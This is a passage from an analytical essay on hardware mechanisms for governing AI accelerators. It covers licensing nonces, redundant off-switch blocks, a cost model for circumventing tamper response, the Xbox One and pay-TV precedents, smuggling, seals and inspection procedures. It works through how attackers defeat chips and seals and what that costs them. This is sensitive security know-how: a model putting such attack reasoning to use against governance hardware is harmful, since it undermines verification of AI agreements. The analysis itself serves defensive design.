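The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Old licences can't be reused because each one is valid for only one nonce. With 128-bit nonces and 36 trillion licences already issued, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^-25. An owner who could generate a billion nonces a second for a year would have about a one in 300 million chance of a match. Reusing a licence is therefore cryptographically infeasible, but only on the physical assumption that nobody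 can bias the random number generator. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to make the generator harder to bias.

The physical argument depends on numbers too. Suppose that a chip has 10,000 blocks and an attacker defeats each one with an independent probability of 0.999. The chance of defeating them all is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. The result is very sensitive to the attacker's skill:

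| Chance of defeating one block | Chance of defeating all 10,000 | Average number of blocks left working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | About 2 × 10^-44 | 100 |
| 0.999 | About 0.00005 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | About 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.99999 | About 0.90 | 0.1 |

At 0.999, someone who attacked 16,000 chips would have roughly an even chance of unlocking at least one, so circumvention would still be feasible by the strict definition. But a single unlocked chip would be of little use to someone trying to build a cluster, and Petrie's stated aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

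The calculation also assumes that the attacker must defeat every block. Petrie says this in one place, but elsewhere says that the attacker must disable the majority. On average ten blocks would survive, so an attacker who could tolerate any ten surviving blocks would succeed 58% of the time. One who needed to disable only a majority would almost always succeed. Chip makers routinely switch off faulty units in a large chip and sell it with the rest working, so a designer would have to show that an attacker could not route work around the surviving blocks in the same way.

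Whether the attacker gets a second attempt matters just as much. If the attacker could try each block twice, the chance of defeating them all would rise from 0.00005 to 0.99. Petrie proposes placing the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that a failed edit is likely to damage the chip. This should work against someone cutting wires, but a failed voltage glitch often leaves the chip intact. For glitches, Petrie suggests checking at random times and resetting the allowance when a detector registers an attack.

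Most importantly, the blocks may not fail independently. If all 10,000 use the same circuit, they share any flaw in it. Even a 1% chance that the attacker finds such a flaw would raise the overall chance of success from 0.005% to about 1%, and an attack using it would probably work on every chip of that design. Beyond a certain point, adding identical blocks barely improves security.

Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use a different signature algorithm, or a counter instead of a random number generator. Others could use a secret key shared with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the public-key methods. But the main design keeps no secrets on the chip, whereas the shared-key blocks would, and they would also create a list of keys that someone could steal.

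One variant uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and a licence must reveal the 50 that the nonce selects. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker might know half the bits. Petrie estimates that they would then need about 2^25 guesses to forge a licence, which would take a year at one guess a second. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker who can reset the block gets a new nonce each time, and some nonces happen to select mostly bits the attacker already knows. Averaged over random nonces, a guess succeeds with a probability of 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million. Even at two seconds per attempt, forging a licence would take about 40 days. A larger store of secret bits would fix the problem, but the example shows that a small detail in the protocol can make a numerical security claim wrong.

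Theft of the authoriser's private key would be a class break, as in Petrie's earlier licensing scheme. The authoriser could not replace the matching public key on chips already made, because that key is part of the circuit. Petrie therefore proposes giving each batch of chips a different key, in addition to requiring several parties to approve each licence.

### The flexHEG standard and state attackers

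The flexHEG memo of August 2024 called for circumvention to be infeasible because, if an AI catastrophe could make later punishment pointless, rival powers would need to be confident that none of them had the technical means to break the rules. According to the memo, such mechanisms were possible, and a concentrated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The memo also predicted that the technology would remove the need for chip registries and even human inspections. But it rated the mechanisms it proposed to use between 2 and 6 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, with a target of at least 7.

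Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne conceded that states could probably defeat the best secure enclosures then available. They still judged from the public literature that this would be very difficult. But they no longer made absolute security a condition for using the hardware, and they brought back inspections, along with intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers. They also pointed out that a state helping to design an enclosure might deliberately leave it vulnerable to a particular laser attack. Its rivals would find this very hard to rule out, even if they could examine the finished product.

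Their concession is a judgement not based on a published attack, but it fits the evidence better than the memo's demand. If a Level 4 card's software is sound, one could reasonably call it infeasible for a dishonest technician to open the card during a maintenance visit and leave with its keys. Nobody has comparable evidence for an accelerator that a state can keep for years and whose enclosure must let out a kilowatt of heat. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate what it would cost a state to defeat each device after the first. For an owner who needs thousands of accelerators, that cost may matter more than whether the first attack is possible.

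## When circumvention costs more per device than it gains

A module that an owner can defeat may still be effective if defeating it on thousands of chips would lose the owner money. Poll's lecture slides, *Attacking smartcards*, apply the same test to bank and travel cards, comparing the attacker's effort with the possible gain. For accelerators, the effort consists of a one-off cost to develop the attack and a cost to repeat it on each device. Even without a figure for the per-device cost, we can work out what it depends on and which parts a designer can raise.

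### The cost of an unlocked device

The calculation needs five quantities:

- F, the one-off cost of developing the attack;
- n, the number of devices the attacker unlocks;
- c, the cost of one attempt, including labour and machine time;
- s, the share of attempts that succeed;
- V, the value of the device the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

To unlock n devices, the attacker needs n/s attempts on average, at a cost of c each. Of these attempts, n(1 − s)/s fail, and each failure loses a device worth V. Adding F and dividing the total by n gives:

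cost per unlocked device = F/n + (c + (1 − s)V)/s

The part after the plus sign is the repeat cost, which does not shrink no matter how many devices the attacker unlocks. It equals (c + V)/s − V, because the attacker pays for 1/s devices and 1/s attempts and keeps one working device.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $10 million, c is $5,000 and V is $30,000. If 80% of attempts succeed, the repeat cost is $13,750 per unlocked device. Adding a share of the $10 million brings the total to $113,750 per device for someone who unlocks 100 devices, and to $14,750 for someone who unlocks 10,000.

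The table shows how the repeat cost changes with the success rate, and what it would be if a failed attempt left the chip unharmed.

| Success rate | Chips destroyed per chip unlocked | Repeat cost if failure destroys the chip | Repeat cost if the chip survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | $6,842 | $5,263 |
| 80% | 0.25 | $13,750 | $6,250 |
| 50% | 1 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 30% | 2.3 | $86,667 | $16,667 |
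| 10% | 9 | $320,000 | $50,000 |

At a success rate of 30%, destroyed chips account for $70,000 of the $86,667. Tamper response can therefore be useful here even if it often fails, because the attacker has to pay for the chips destroyed in failed attempts. It works best when the attack is also unreliable. Against an attacker who succeeds 95% of the time, it adds less than $1,600 per device.

Raising the one-off cost does much less against a large operation. For 10,000 devices, another $10 million of development work adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Cutting the success rate from 80% to 70% adds $6,250 per device, the same as another $62.5 million of development work.

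*Tamper Resistance* describes a salesman who relied on the one-off cost. In 1986 he assured Anderson, then a banker, that smartcards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. A forger who made a million cards would spend $20 a card on machinery, and an attacker who found another way in wouldn't need the machinery.

If each unlocked device is worth G to the attacker, and n is large enough to ignore F, the attack pays when s is greater than (c + V)/(G + V). With the same illustrative figures, a gain of $30,000 makes the attack worthwhile above a success rate of 58%. For a gain of $90,000 the threshold is 29%, and for $300,000 it is 11%. A designer therefore has to know roughly what the attacker stands to gain before saying how reliable the tamper response needs to be. (A covert attacker would also have to count the penalty for being caught, which this calculation leaves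 out.)

A red team could measure the success rate. If it attacked 50 protected accelerators and unlocked 15, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The repeat cost would then be between about $48,000 and $164,000. This range is wide but much better than no estimate, and the chips would cost at most $1.5 million. The result would still overstate the module's resistance, since real attackers may practise for longer and become more skilled.

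### Machine time

Machine time, like money, limits how many chips an attacker can target. Suppose that each attempt takes ten hours on a specialised machine, such as a focused ion beam, and that each machine works 8,000 hours a year. Attacking 100,000 chips would take a million machine-hours, or 125 machine-years. Finishing in a month would require 1,500 machines.

Failed attempts add to this time. Getting 100,000 working chips would take 156 machine-years at a success rate of 80% and 417 at 30%.

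A slow attack also gains less. The first 125 machine-years of work would take 40 machines a little over three years. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, that is about as long as an old generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development, so many of the chips would be close to obsolete by the time the attacker reached them.

The hourly price of the equipment does not reflect this limit. An ion beam rents for $100 an hour, so ten hours add only $1,000 to each attempt. But laboratories charge that rate for occasional bookings, and an attacker could not count on renting hundreds of machines at the same price or without being noticed. Operators may be harder to find than machines. *Tamper Resistance* identifies skilled reverse engineers as the scarce resource now that the equipment can be rented. They are needed mostly to develop the attack, so their scarcity limits how soon it can start.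 How fast it can then spread depends on whether technicians can follow the procedure.

Some defences work mainly by making an attack take more machine time. Protective coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride can force the ion-beam operator to go slowly, because electrical charge would otherwise build up and damage the chip. A coating that raised the time per chip from ten hours to twenty would add about $1,000 to the cost of an attempt, which would matter little to an attacker, but it would also double the number of machines needed to meet a deadline.

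None of this slows an attack that needs only an adapter on the circuit board.

### How evaluators score finding and repeating an attack

Smartcard evaluators already distinguish between the two costs. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying security products, laboratories attack a product and give each attack a points score, called its attack potential, which is meant to represent the effort the whole attack requires.

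The rules for rating attacks on smartcards are in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which European certification bodies maintain. Evaluators score an attack in two phases. "Identification" covers finding the attack and showing that it works, and "exploitation" covers repeating it. The factors include time, equipment, access to the product, and the attacker's expertise and knowledge of it. The phases can differ enormously in difficulty, because an attack that took experts months to find may be easy to repeat once somebody publishes a script.

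The evaluators then add the two scores. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a total of 15 or less earns no rating. A product that scores 16 to 20 counts as resistant to attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", and 25 to 30 "moderate". The general Common Criteria method, used for products other than smartcards, does not separate the phases.

For a governance module, adding the scores discards the most useful information, which is how an attack's cost divides between developing it and repeating it. One attack might cost $10 million to develop and $500 to repeat, while another costs $500,000 to develop and $50,000 to repeat. If both always succeed, an attacker who wants ten chips would choose the second, at $100,000 per chip instead of about $1 million. For 10,000 chips, the first attack costs $1,500 per chip and the second $50,050. The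 two attacks could easily have the same total score, even though a module that only the second can defeat is about 33 times as expensive to circumvent at that scale.

*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, extends the method to "security boxes", which resemble an enclosure around an accelerator more than a smartcard does. It also scores the phases separately and adds them up. Evaluators already have to document both phases, so a regulator could ask for the exploitation score on its own and set a minimum for it. That score is in points rather than dollars, so the regulator would still need to estimate the attack's success rate and how many chips the attacker ruins.

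### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One console, released in November 2013, is one of the few products with a published economic target for resistance to physical attacks. Like a governance module, it has to resist attacks by its owner. Console makers sell the hardware below cost and make their money on games, so they lose a lot if owners can run pirated copies.

Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explained how Microsoft set out to make modifying a console cost more than it gained. According to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report by the firmware company 3mdeb on a talk Chen gave that autumn, the modification had to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Someone who expected to copy fewer than ten games would then save money by buying them.

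Microsoft's engineers used this figure to decide which attacks to ignore. They assumed that the owner could tap or imitate anything connected to the main processor, so they designed it to treat all data from the disk, the flash memory and even the working memory as untrusted. But they treated the processor's own circuits as safe because modifying features only 28 nanometres across would be uneconomic, though not necessarily impossible. According to *Tamper Resistance*, ion beams can work at resolutions below 10 nanometres. At $100 an hour, $600 pays for six hours with one. An attacker who gains $30,000 from each accelerator could pay for 300 hours, so the makers of a governance module could not ignore silicon attacks as Microsoft did.

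Microsoft also tried to make attackers repeat their initial work for each software version. According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft signed the main layers of software separately and tied them to keys that changed between versions. Breaking one version therefore didn't let anyone decrypt or run the next. Pay-TV companies had used a similar method in the 1990s. Each card held several keys or algorithms, and when pirate cards appeared, the company broadcast a command that switched legitimate cards to different keys or algorithms. The pirates' customers lost their channels until someone repeated the attack.

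The Xbox One's boot ROM, the first code to run, could not be renewed in this way because it was fixed in the silicon. Every console of the original design shared it. It went unbroken for about 12 years, until security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a fault-injection attack against it at the RE//verse conference in 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls the attack the first successful compromise of the boot ROM and says that no update can repair the flaw. According to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026), the attack works only on the 2013 model and needs several hardware modifications, which puts it beyond most owners.

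Gaasedelen's numbers fit the cost formula well. He had to cause two faults in the same start-up, each with about a 1% chance of success, so about one try in 10,000 worked. Finding reliable settings took millions of tries. This was affordable because the console survived every failure and could restart. If a try took five seconds, 10,000 tries would take about 14 hours and cost little more than the electricity. If each failure had destroyed a $300 console, one success would have cost about $3 million.

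A protected accelerator would not have to disable itself after the first failed start. Suppose it did so permanently after 1,000 failures, far more than a data-centre chip should ever have. An attacker who succeeds once in 10,000 tries would then have about a 9.5% chance of unlocking the chip before losing it. With the same $5,000 and $30,000 as before, the repeat cost would be about $338,000.

The counter would have to keep recording failures even when an attacker tries to stop it. Users of some early payphone cards got unlimited calls by putting sticky tape over the contact that supplied the voltage for writing to the card's memory. Anderson recommends that a PIN counter use up one of the allowed tries before checking the PIN, and restore it only if the PIN is correct. An accelerator could likewise record each start as a failure until the start has completed.

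It is hard to say how much of the Xbox One's record was due to the cost of an attack and how much to the low gain. In March 2026, some commenters on Hacker News thought that few people had bothered to attack it, since most of the games were also available on PC and Microsoft let owners run their own programs in an official developer mode. Others said that the people who had broken the previous Xbox badly wanted to break this one but couldn't. These are forum comments, and both explanations could be partly right.

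Comparing the Xbox One with Sony's PlayStation 4, released at about the same time, does not settle the question. Kotaku, a games site, says that hackers were considered to have broken the PlayStation 4 by 2016, but Chen wrote in a 2019 abstract that nobody had cracked either console to enable piracy or cheating. The two sources may define a broken console differently. The PlayStation 4 also outsold the Xbox One two to one, so attackers had more to gain from breaking it.

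Whether the $600 target has now failed depends on whether the attack becomes cheaper. TechSpot reports speculation that developers could turn it into something like a mod-chip, which would lower the price for everyone else. It also notes that newer models have largely replaced the console, so Microsoft has little left to lose. The design therefore did well as an economic defence. It is weaker evidence for AI chips, because lasting 12 years on the market does not show that a design would withstand 12 years of work by a state's laboratories.

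### What else the attacker could buy

Nobody will pay more to unlock an accelerator than an equivalent unrestricted one would cost. In the example with 10,000 devices and an 80% success rate, the attacker pays $30,000 for each accelerator and another $14,750 to unlock it, or $44,750 altogether. The attack makes sense only if every other way of getting the same computing power costs more.

Smuggled chips are the main alternative today. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 28 clusters the size of Llama 3's. Feldgoise stresses that such estimates are very uncertain, because researchers have to infer the total from the smuggling that investigators have detected. Smuggling is easy partly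 because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and someone can divert it at each sale.

Unlocking 225,000 chips a year would keep about 350 machines fully occupied, assuming ten machine-hours per attempt and an 80% success rate.

Smuggling also looks cheaper than circumvention. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is at most $37,500 per chip, compared with the $44,750 it would cost to buy and unlock one. The comparison is rough, because the $300 million may include other equipment and I based the $44,750 on invented figures. Still, it suggests that attacking a security module makes little commercial sense while smugglers can get chips that don't have one.

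That would change once every new accelerator had a module. A smuggled chip would still need a licence, so smuggling would only supply chips for someone to attack, and each failed attack that ruined a chip would lose the attacker the price paid to the smuggler. Location checks could also lead smugglers to spend money on defeating the hardware, because the checks work only if the chip can prove its identity. CSET's researchers found that the most cost-effective method is to estimate a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between it and trusted servers. Feldgoise expects such checks to raise the cost of smuggling, though he says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

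**Rented computation** suits someone with a single project. At an illustrative $3 per accelerator-hour, renting 10,000 accelerators for 90 days costs $64.8 million, while unlocking 10,000 already owned costs $147.5 million. Renting is cheaper for projects shorter than about 200 days. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can split the work among several providers or countries. But the provider's accelerators may also have modules, so renting is more useful for getting around rules about who may own chips than rules about what anyone may train.

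Unrestricted chips may also be on sale legally. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the US decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China helps Chinese companies make up for their lack of computing power in the short term, but does not seem to have weakened China's effort to produce its own chips. If the Chinese chips have no module that a foreign regulator controls, their price limits what a Chinese company would pay to unlock an American one. Ansari adds that a buyer can combine many weaker chips, with some loss of efficiency.

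Closing off these alternatives makes an attack more valuable. Pay-TV companies discovered this in 1993, when the satellite broadcasts of *Star Trek* that people across Europe had been watching were suddenly encrypted. Viewers in some countries, including Germany, could not buy a legal subscription. According to *Tamper Resistance*, this motivated many keen computer science and engineering students to look for weaknesses in the pay-TV cards. A regulator who stops smuggling should therefore expect more attacks on the modules and have stronger modules ready.

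### Where the argument fails

The economic argument is weak when an attacker needs to break only one device, as when stealing a model's weights or a signing key that a careless verifier accepts for any machine. In the example, breaking one device costs about $10 million, nearly all of it for development. A rival could well pay that for a model that cost ten times as much to train.

A class break brings the cost of each attempt close to zero and the success rate close to 100% across a whole fleet. Only the development cost remains, and $10 million spread across 100,000 accelerators is $100 each.

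Sometimes the attacker doesn't pay for the development. Poll distinguishes between professionals, who attack cards for money, and hobbyists, who want fame or publicity. The low value of a $600 target does not deter a researcher who wants to be the first to break a famous console, and once the researcher publishes the method, everyone else gets it free. In the example with 100 devices, free development would cut the cost of each from $113,750 to $13,750. Pay-TV pirates saved money another way, by hiring commercial laboratories that already took chips apart for patent disputes. It seems safest for a designer to count only on the repeat cost.

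The cost argument is weakest against a state that values the result above any market price. At a 30% success rate, unlocking 10,000 accelerators would cost about $877 million and use up 33,333 chips. A company would look for a cheaper option, but a government might accept that price if it believed it was losing a race for a decisive technology.

If that government had already left a treaty and its licences had run out, it would lose even less when chips were destroyed, since locked accelerators would be useless to it unless it could unlock them. Tamper response would then limit its number of working chips rather than its budget. A state with 100,000 locked accelerators and no way to buy more would end up with about 30,000 working ones, still nearly twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

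## Tamper evidence and how an inspector examines a chip

A tamper response has to work within moments of an attack, even on an unplugged chip, and it must not destroy accelerators by mistake. Tamper evidence only has to last until someone looks at it. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so it could be simpler and quicker to build. False alarms also do less harm, because they lead to a second examination instead of a destroyed chip.

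Tamper evidence is useful only once someone examines the device, and until then the owner can use whatever they have unlocked. But giving inspectors access can partly make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras straight away, whereas most of the other methods they describe need years of research.

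The inspector also needs a trusted record of the untouched device. An inspector can't learn much from a scratch or an unusual solder joint without knowing whether it was there when the chip left the factory. Someone other than the owner should make the record before the owner takes possession, and the owner must not be able to change it later. Under a treaty, each government could keep its own copy.

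### What an inspector can compare

The table compares six kinds of evidence. The time for the enclosure scan comes from research on capacitive covers. The other times are rough estimates, because there seem to be no published figures for accelerators.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal on the enclosure | Someone opened the enclosure | A skilled opening, or anything done before sealing | Minutes |
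| Photographed random pattern | Someone replaced or disturbed the marked surface | Entry through an unmarked surface | Minutes |
| PUF identity inside the chip | A different chip with the same serial number | Changes elsewhere on the genuine chip | Seconds |
| Enclosure measurement | Holes and damaged conductors | Holes too small for the sensor | About 50 milliseconds per scan |
| X-ray or electrical comparison | Added, missing or rewired parts | Small edits inside the chip | Minutes to hours |
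| Destructive examination | Cut or added wires inside the chip | Attacks that leave no physical trace | Days or weeks |

A random pattern can be as simple as reflective flakes in clear resin, spread over a seam or a screw. The flakes settle at positions and angles that nobody can easily reproduce. The manufacturer photographs them, and years later the inspector photographs them again and compares the two images. Some fibre-optic seals already work this way, using a picture of the end of the fibre bundle. On an accelerator, the resin would have to survive years of heating and cooling without cracking, or it would cause false alarms.

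A PUF identity, like a fingerprint, shows only which chip the inspector has. O'Gara and colleagues note that PUFs built from a chip's memory cells, unlike PUF enclosures, do not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

X-rays can show an extra wire or a missing component on a circuit board. Edits inside the chip are much harder to find. Suppose an attacker changes an area 10 micrometres square on an 820 mm² chip, which has 8.2 million squares of that size. If the inspector could image one square per second in enough detail, scanning a single layer would take 95 days. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the complexity of modern chips makes it harder both for attackers to find their target and for defenders to find hidden malicious circuits.

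The inspector therefore has to know where an edit would be useful to the attacker. If the chip has a single governance module, the attacker might need only one edit. Petrie's proposal for thousands of off-switches on each chip could help, although he designed them for another purpose. If an attacker edited half of 10,000 blocks, an inspector who examined ten at random would have a 99.9% chance of picking at least one edited block.

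Destructive examination gives the most detail. A laboratory strips the chip and photographs each layer, so the owner doesn't get it back. Ansari grades physical inspection in general as currently deployable, though labour-intensive. But he also cites a framework for AI auditing that puts destructive testing of hardware samples in its highest level of assurance, a level the framework describes as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Inspectors could count and photograph chips now, but it would take much longer to develop the laboratories, reference data and agreements needed to look for a cut wire.

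Even a perfect laboratory examination of the chip would miss some attacks, because side-channel measurements and voltage glitches can leave the silicon unchanged. The best place to look for evidence of these attacks is the enclosure, since the attacker would have to open it to connect the equipment. But an attack that needs only an external power cable may leave no physical evidence.

### The record of security seals

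The best evidence on seals comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where Roger Johnston led a team that tried to open seals and leave them looking untouched. The team started with a few dozen designs. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79, and *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) covered 94, with computer tampering in mind. By the time of *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), the team had closely studied 244 designs and defeated all of them, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

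| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Supplies for each further attack | $0.62 | $0.05 |

The figures leave out practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack. Even the most resistant of the 244 seals took only about 30 minutes to defeat. In an earlier set of tests, times were slower, ranging from three seconds to two hours with an average of four minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

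Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the average attack time. With electronic seals, inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal had obvious physical damage.

These tests are about 20 years old and did not cover the newest seals, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that seal technology has advanced little over many decades. It says the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses a coin-sized metal cup that snaps shut over a loop of wire.

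About 60% of the attacks Johnston's team devised had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. Many of these countermeasures change how people use the seals. The team recommended training inspectors in the weaknesses of the particular seal they check, giving them an untouched example for comparison, and disposing of used seals carefully. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never made the simple changes that would help. *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001) also notes that sophisticated technology does not automatically make a seal more secure.

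An experiment with ancient-style clay seals shows why inspectors need an untouched example. Volunteers who tried to pick out forged impressions were wrong almost a third of the time. The forgeries were 7.5 to 9.5% smaller than the originals, a difference that is easy to overlook without an original to measure against.

The team's most original recommendation was the "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve signs of an intrusion until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to remove them. An anti-evidence seal holds a secret code from the start and erases it when someone opens the container. If the correct code is still there at the next visit, the seal has not detected an intrusion. A four-byte code has 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess it. Inspectors must also report the code to headquarters, which proves that they checked the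 seal. One prototype used less than $8 worth of parts.

A governance module's signing key can serve as anti-evidence if an intrusion destroys it. PUF enclosures destroy the key upon intrusion even when unplugged, which is a good reason to prefer them to ordinary seals, although they still need testing on accelerators.

### Defeating one seal and defeating thousands

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that researchers have broken seals of this kind, but they argue that it would probably be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

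Johnston's figures undermine the reply if it is only about the seals. At 1.4 minutes each, ten practised people could open 16,000 sealed accelerators in about 37 hours, with supplies costing less than $10,000. If racks were sealed instead of single accelerators, one person could open all 223 rack seals in about five hours.

The reply is more convincing when it covers the rest of the operation. The attackers must also get past cameras, keep their colleagues quiet, and defeat the module behind each seal. If defeating a module takes ten hours on an ion beam, the time spent on its seal hardly matters. The attackers would also make mistakes. If one opening in 1,000 left visible damage, opening the seals on all 16,000 accelerators in a cluster would leave about 16 damaged seals for inspectors to find.

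Many data centres already have cameras running day and night, but the owner controls them. Inspectors would need their own cameras, protected against tampering. Cameras also help less if the attack behind the seal is quick, such as fitting an adapter to a circuit board. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The reports suggest that people can rework boards on an industrial scale, although those workers didn't have to hide anything from an inspector.

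*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) warns that seals in future treaties are at particular risk of becoming "security theater", which looks like protection but provides little. Security theater is most dangerous when nobody recognises it or when it replaces something better. For accelerators, it seems wise to use seals to detect careless tampering and to rely on other evidence to detect more careful tampering.

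### One examination from serial number to verdict

Suppose an inspector wants to examine one accelerator in a sealed tray of eight. The inspector draws its serial number at random from a register and announces it only once a colleague is in the data hall, because with a day's warning the owner could repair or replace the chip. An inspector must then keep the tray in sight or under seal until the verdict.

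An inspector first checks that the chip is the right one. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers are not robust against an adversary, and estimates that identities based on a private key or a PUF are one to three years away. A chip with a private key would prove its identity by signing a new random number from the inspector, which a counterfeit without the key cannot do.

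If the owner has extracted the key, a different device could produce the signature, so the inspector also compares the chip's surface pattern or PUF with the factory record. Ordinary inventory tags are a poor substitute. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, found that radio tags were easy to copy or move from one object to another because they were designed for stocktaking rather than to prevent cheating.

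An owner might also keep the genuine module and replace the accelerator it is supposed to control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that each checks the other's identity and does not work with a replacement. The inspector can then test whether the module and the accelerator still authenticate each other.

Before the tray leaves the rack, the owner will want to remove any model weights and private data. But wiping everything could also remove altered firmware, which is exactly what the inspector is looking for. The order therefore matters:

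1. The module signs a report on its firmware and logs, and the inspector copies the firmware for comparison.
2. The owner erases their own data while the inspector watches, but leaves the chip's identity keys in place.
3. The owner switches off the power and waits for the contents of working memory to fade.

The signed report is useful only if nobody has tampered with the module, so the inspector must check the report against the copied firmware and the physical evidence. Detailed X-rays could reveal chip makers' secret designs. One solution is a machine that compares the new X-ray with the reference image and displays only whether they match. Both sides would have to inspect this machine, and neither could take it away alone.

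O'Gara and colleagues point out that military and government work is especially sensitive, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to race faster. Developers would find it easier to accept an inspector examining a powered-down chip than monitoring the chip while it runs.

Custody is hard to maintain because the inspectors are on the owner's site. According to Johnston, Warner and colleagues, treaty inspectors may not be allowed to handle the items, so they can only watch while the facility's staff fit and remove the seals, which gives the staff an opportunity to cheat. Anti-evidence seals would help, and so would a "choose or keep" rule. For example, the owner could provide several identical containers, and the inspector would choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. An owner who had tampered with one container could not predict whether it would be used or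 taken apart.

The tray can then travel to the laboratory in a container with one seal from each side. The inspectors also need checks, because a bribed inspector could clear a tampered chip. Johnston, Warner and colleagues criticised the IAEA in 2005 for doing little or no background checking of its employees. Sending two inspectors from rival countries would make bribery harder, but it would also double the number of people who might steal the owner's secrets.

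Suppose the inspector finds in the laboratory that the tray's seal is newer than the one in the factory record and that someone has replaced a voltage regulator. This could be tampering or an ordinary repair. Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that prevent repairs from disguising tampering. A good rule would require a log entry, photographs from before and after, and the old part, so that the inspector can test whether it really failed. Inspectors could not attend every repair in a large cluster unless they were stationed on site, but they could treat any change missing from the log as a failed examination. This would stop the owner from inventing a repair afterwards.

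The inspection should have three possible outcomes. If the chip matches its record, the owner gets it back with a new seal. If the inspector can use the log to explain every difference, they update the record. If a difference remains unexplained, the laboratory moves on to slower tests and finally takes the chip apart. Owners should get a replacement for any chip that turns out not to have been tampered with, or they will have a good reason to oppose destructive examination.

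### The recognition probability d

An inspector can examine a tampered chip and find no sign of tampering. Let d be the probability that an examination recognises a tampered chip. At d = 0.8, inspectors would miss one in five of the tampered chips they examined.

A value of d means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of untouched chips that the examination wrongly flags. An inspector who tosses a coin for each chip has a d of 0.5 but also flags half of the untouched chips, so the verdicts are worthless. Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had opened, and the experts did no better than random guessing.

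False alarms matter most when tampering is rare. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 chips, ten of which have been altered, using a method that detects an altered chip with probability d = 0.9 and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. They would flag about nine altered chips and 100 unaltered ones. If they re-examined the flagged chips by an independent method with the same error rates, about eight altered chips and one unaltered chip would remain flagged. The second examination makes an accusation much more reliable, but it lowers the overall d from 0.9 to 0.81.

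The value of d also depends on the kind of attack. It might be close to 1 for a drill hole through a PUF enclosure and close to 0 for a glitch that leaves no mark. Attackers will choose a method with a low d if they can afford it, and an owner who buys the same X-ray machine as the inspectors can practise until the altered chips pass.

No one seems to have published a measurement of d for any AI accelerator. The seal tests suggest that d could be very low when a trained attacker faces an ordinary inspector, but they involved much simpler objects. The radio experiments by Staat and colleagues are of little use for estimating d, because the needle was still in the server during the measurements. An inspector who arrives a month later has to find what the needle left behind. Tests of drilled PUF covers are more relevant because the hole remains, but those covers did not enclose an accelerator.

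The way to measure d is a blind trial. A red team would alter 30 accelerators and mix them with untouched ones, and inspectors would try to identify the altered ones. If they identified 24 of the 30, the estimate of d would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. Identifying all 30 would give 95% confidence that d was above 90% for that kind of attack. The red team should have the same equipment as the inspectors and plenty of time to practise. Petrie and Aarne include red-team testing in their plan for a first tamper-evident enclosure, and measuring d there would add little to the cost. Until d has been measured, anyone planning inspections should check whether the plan still works if d is as low as 10%.

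## How many chips to inspect, and when

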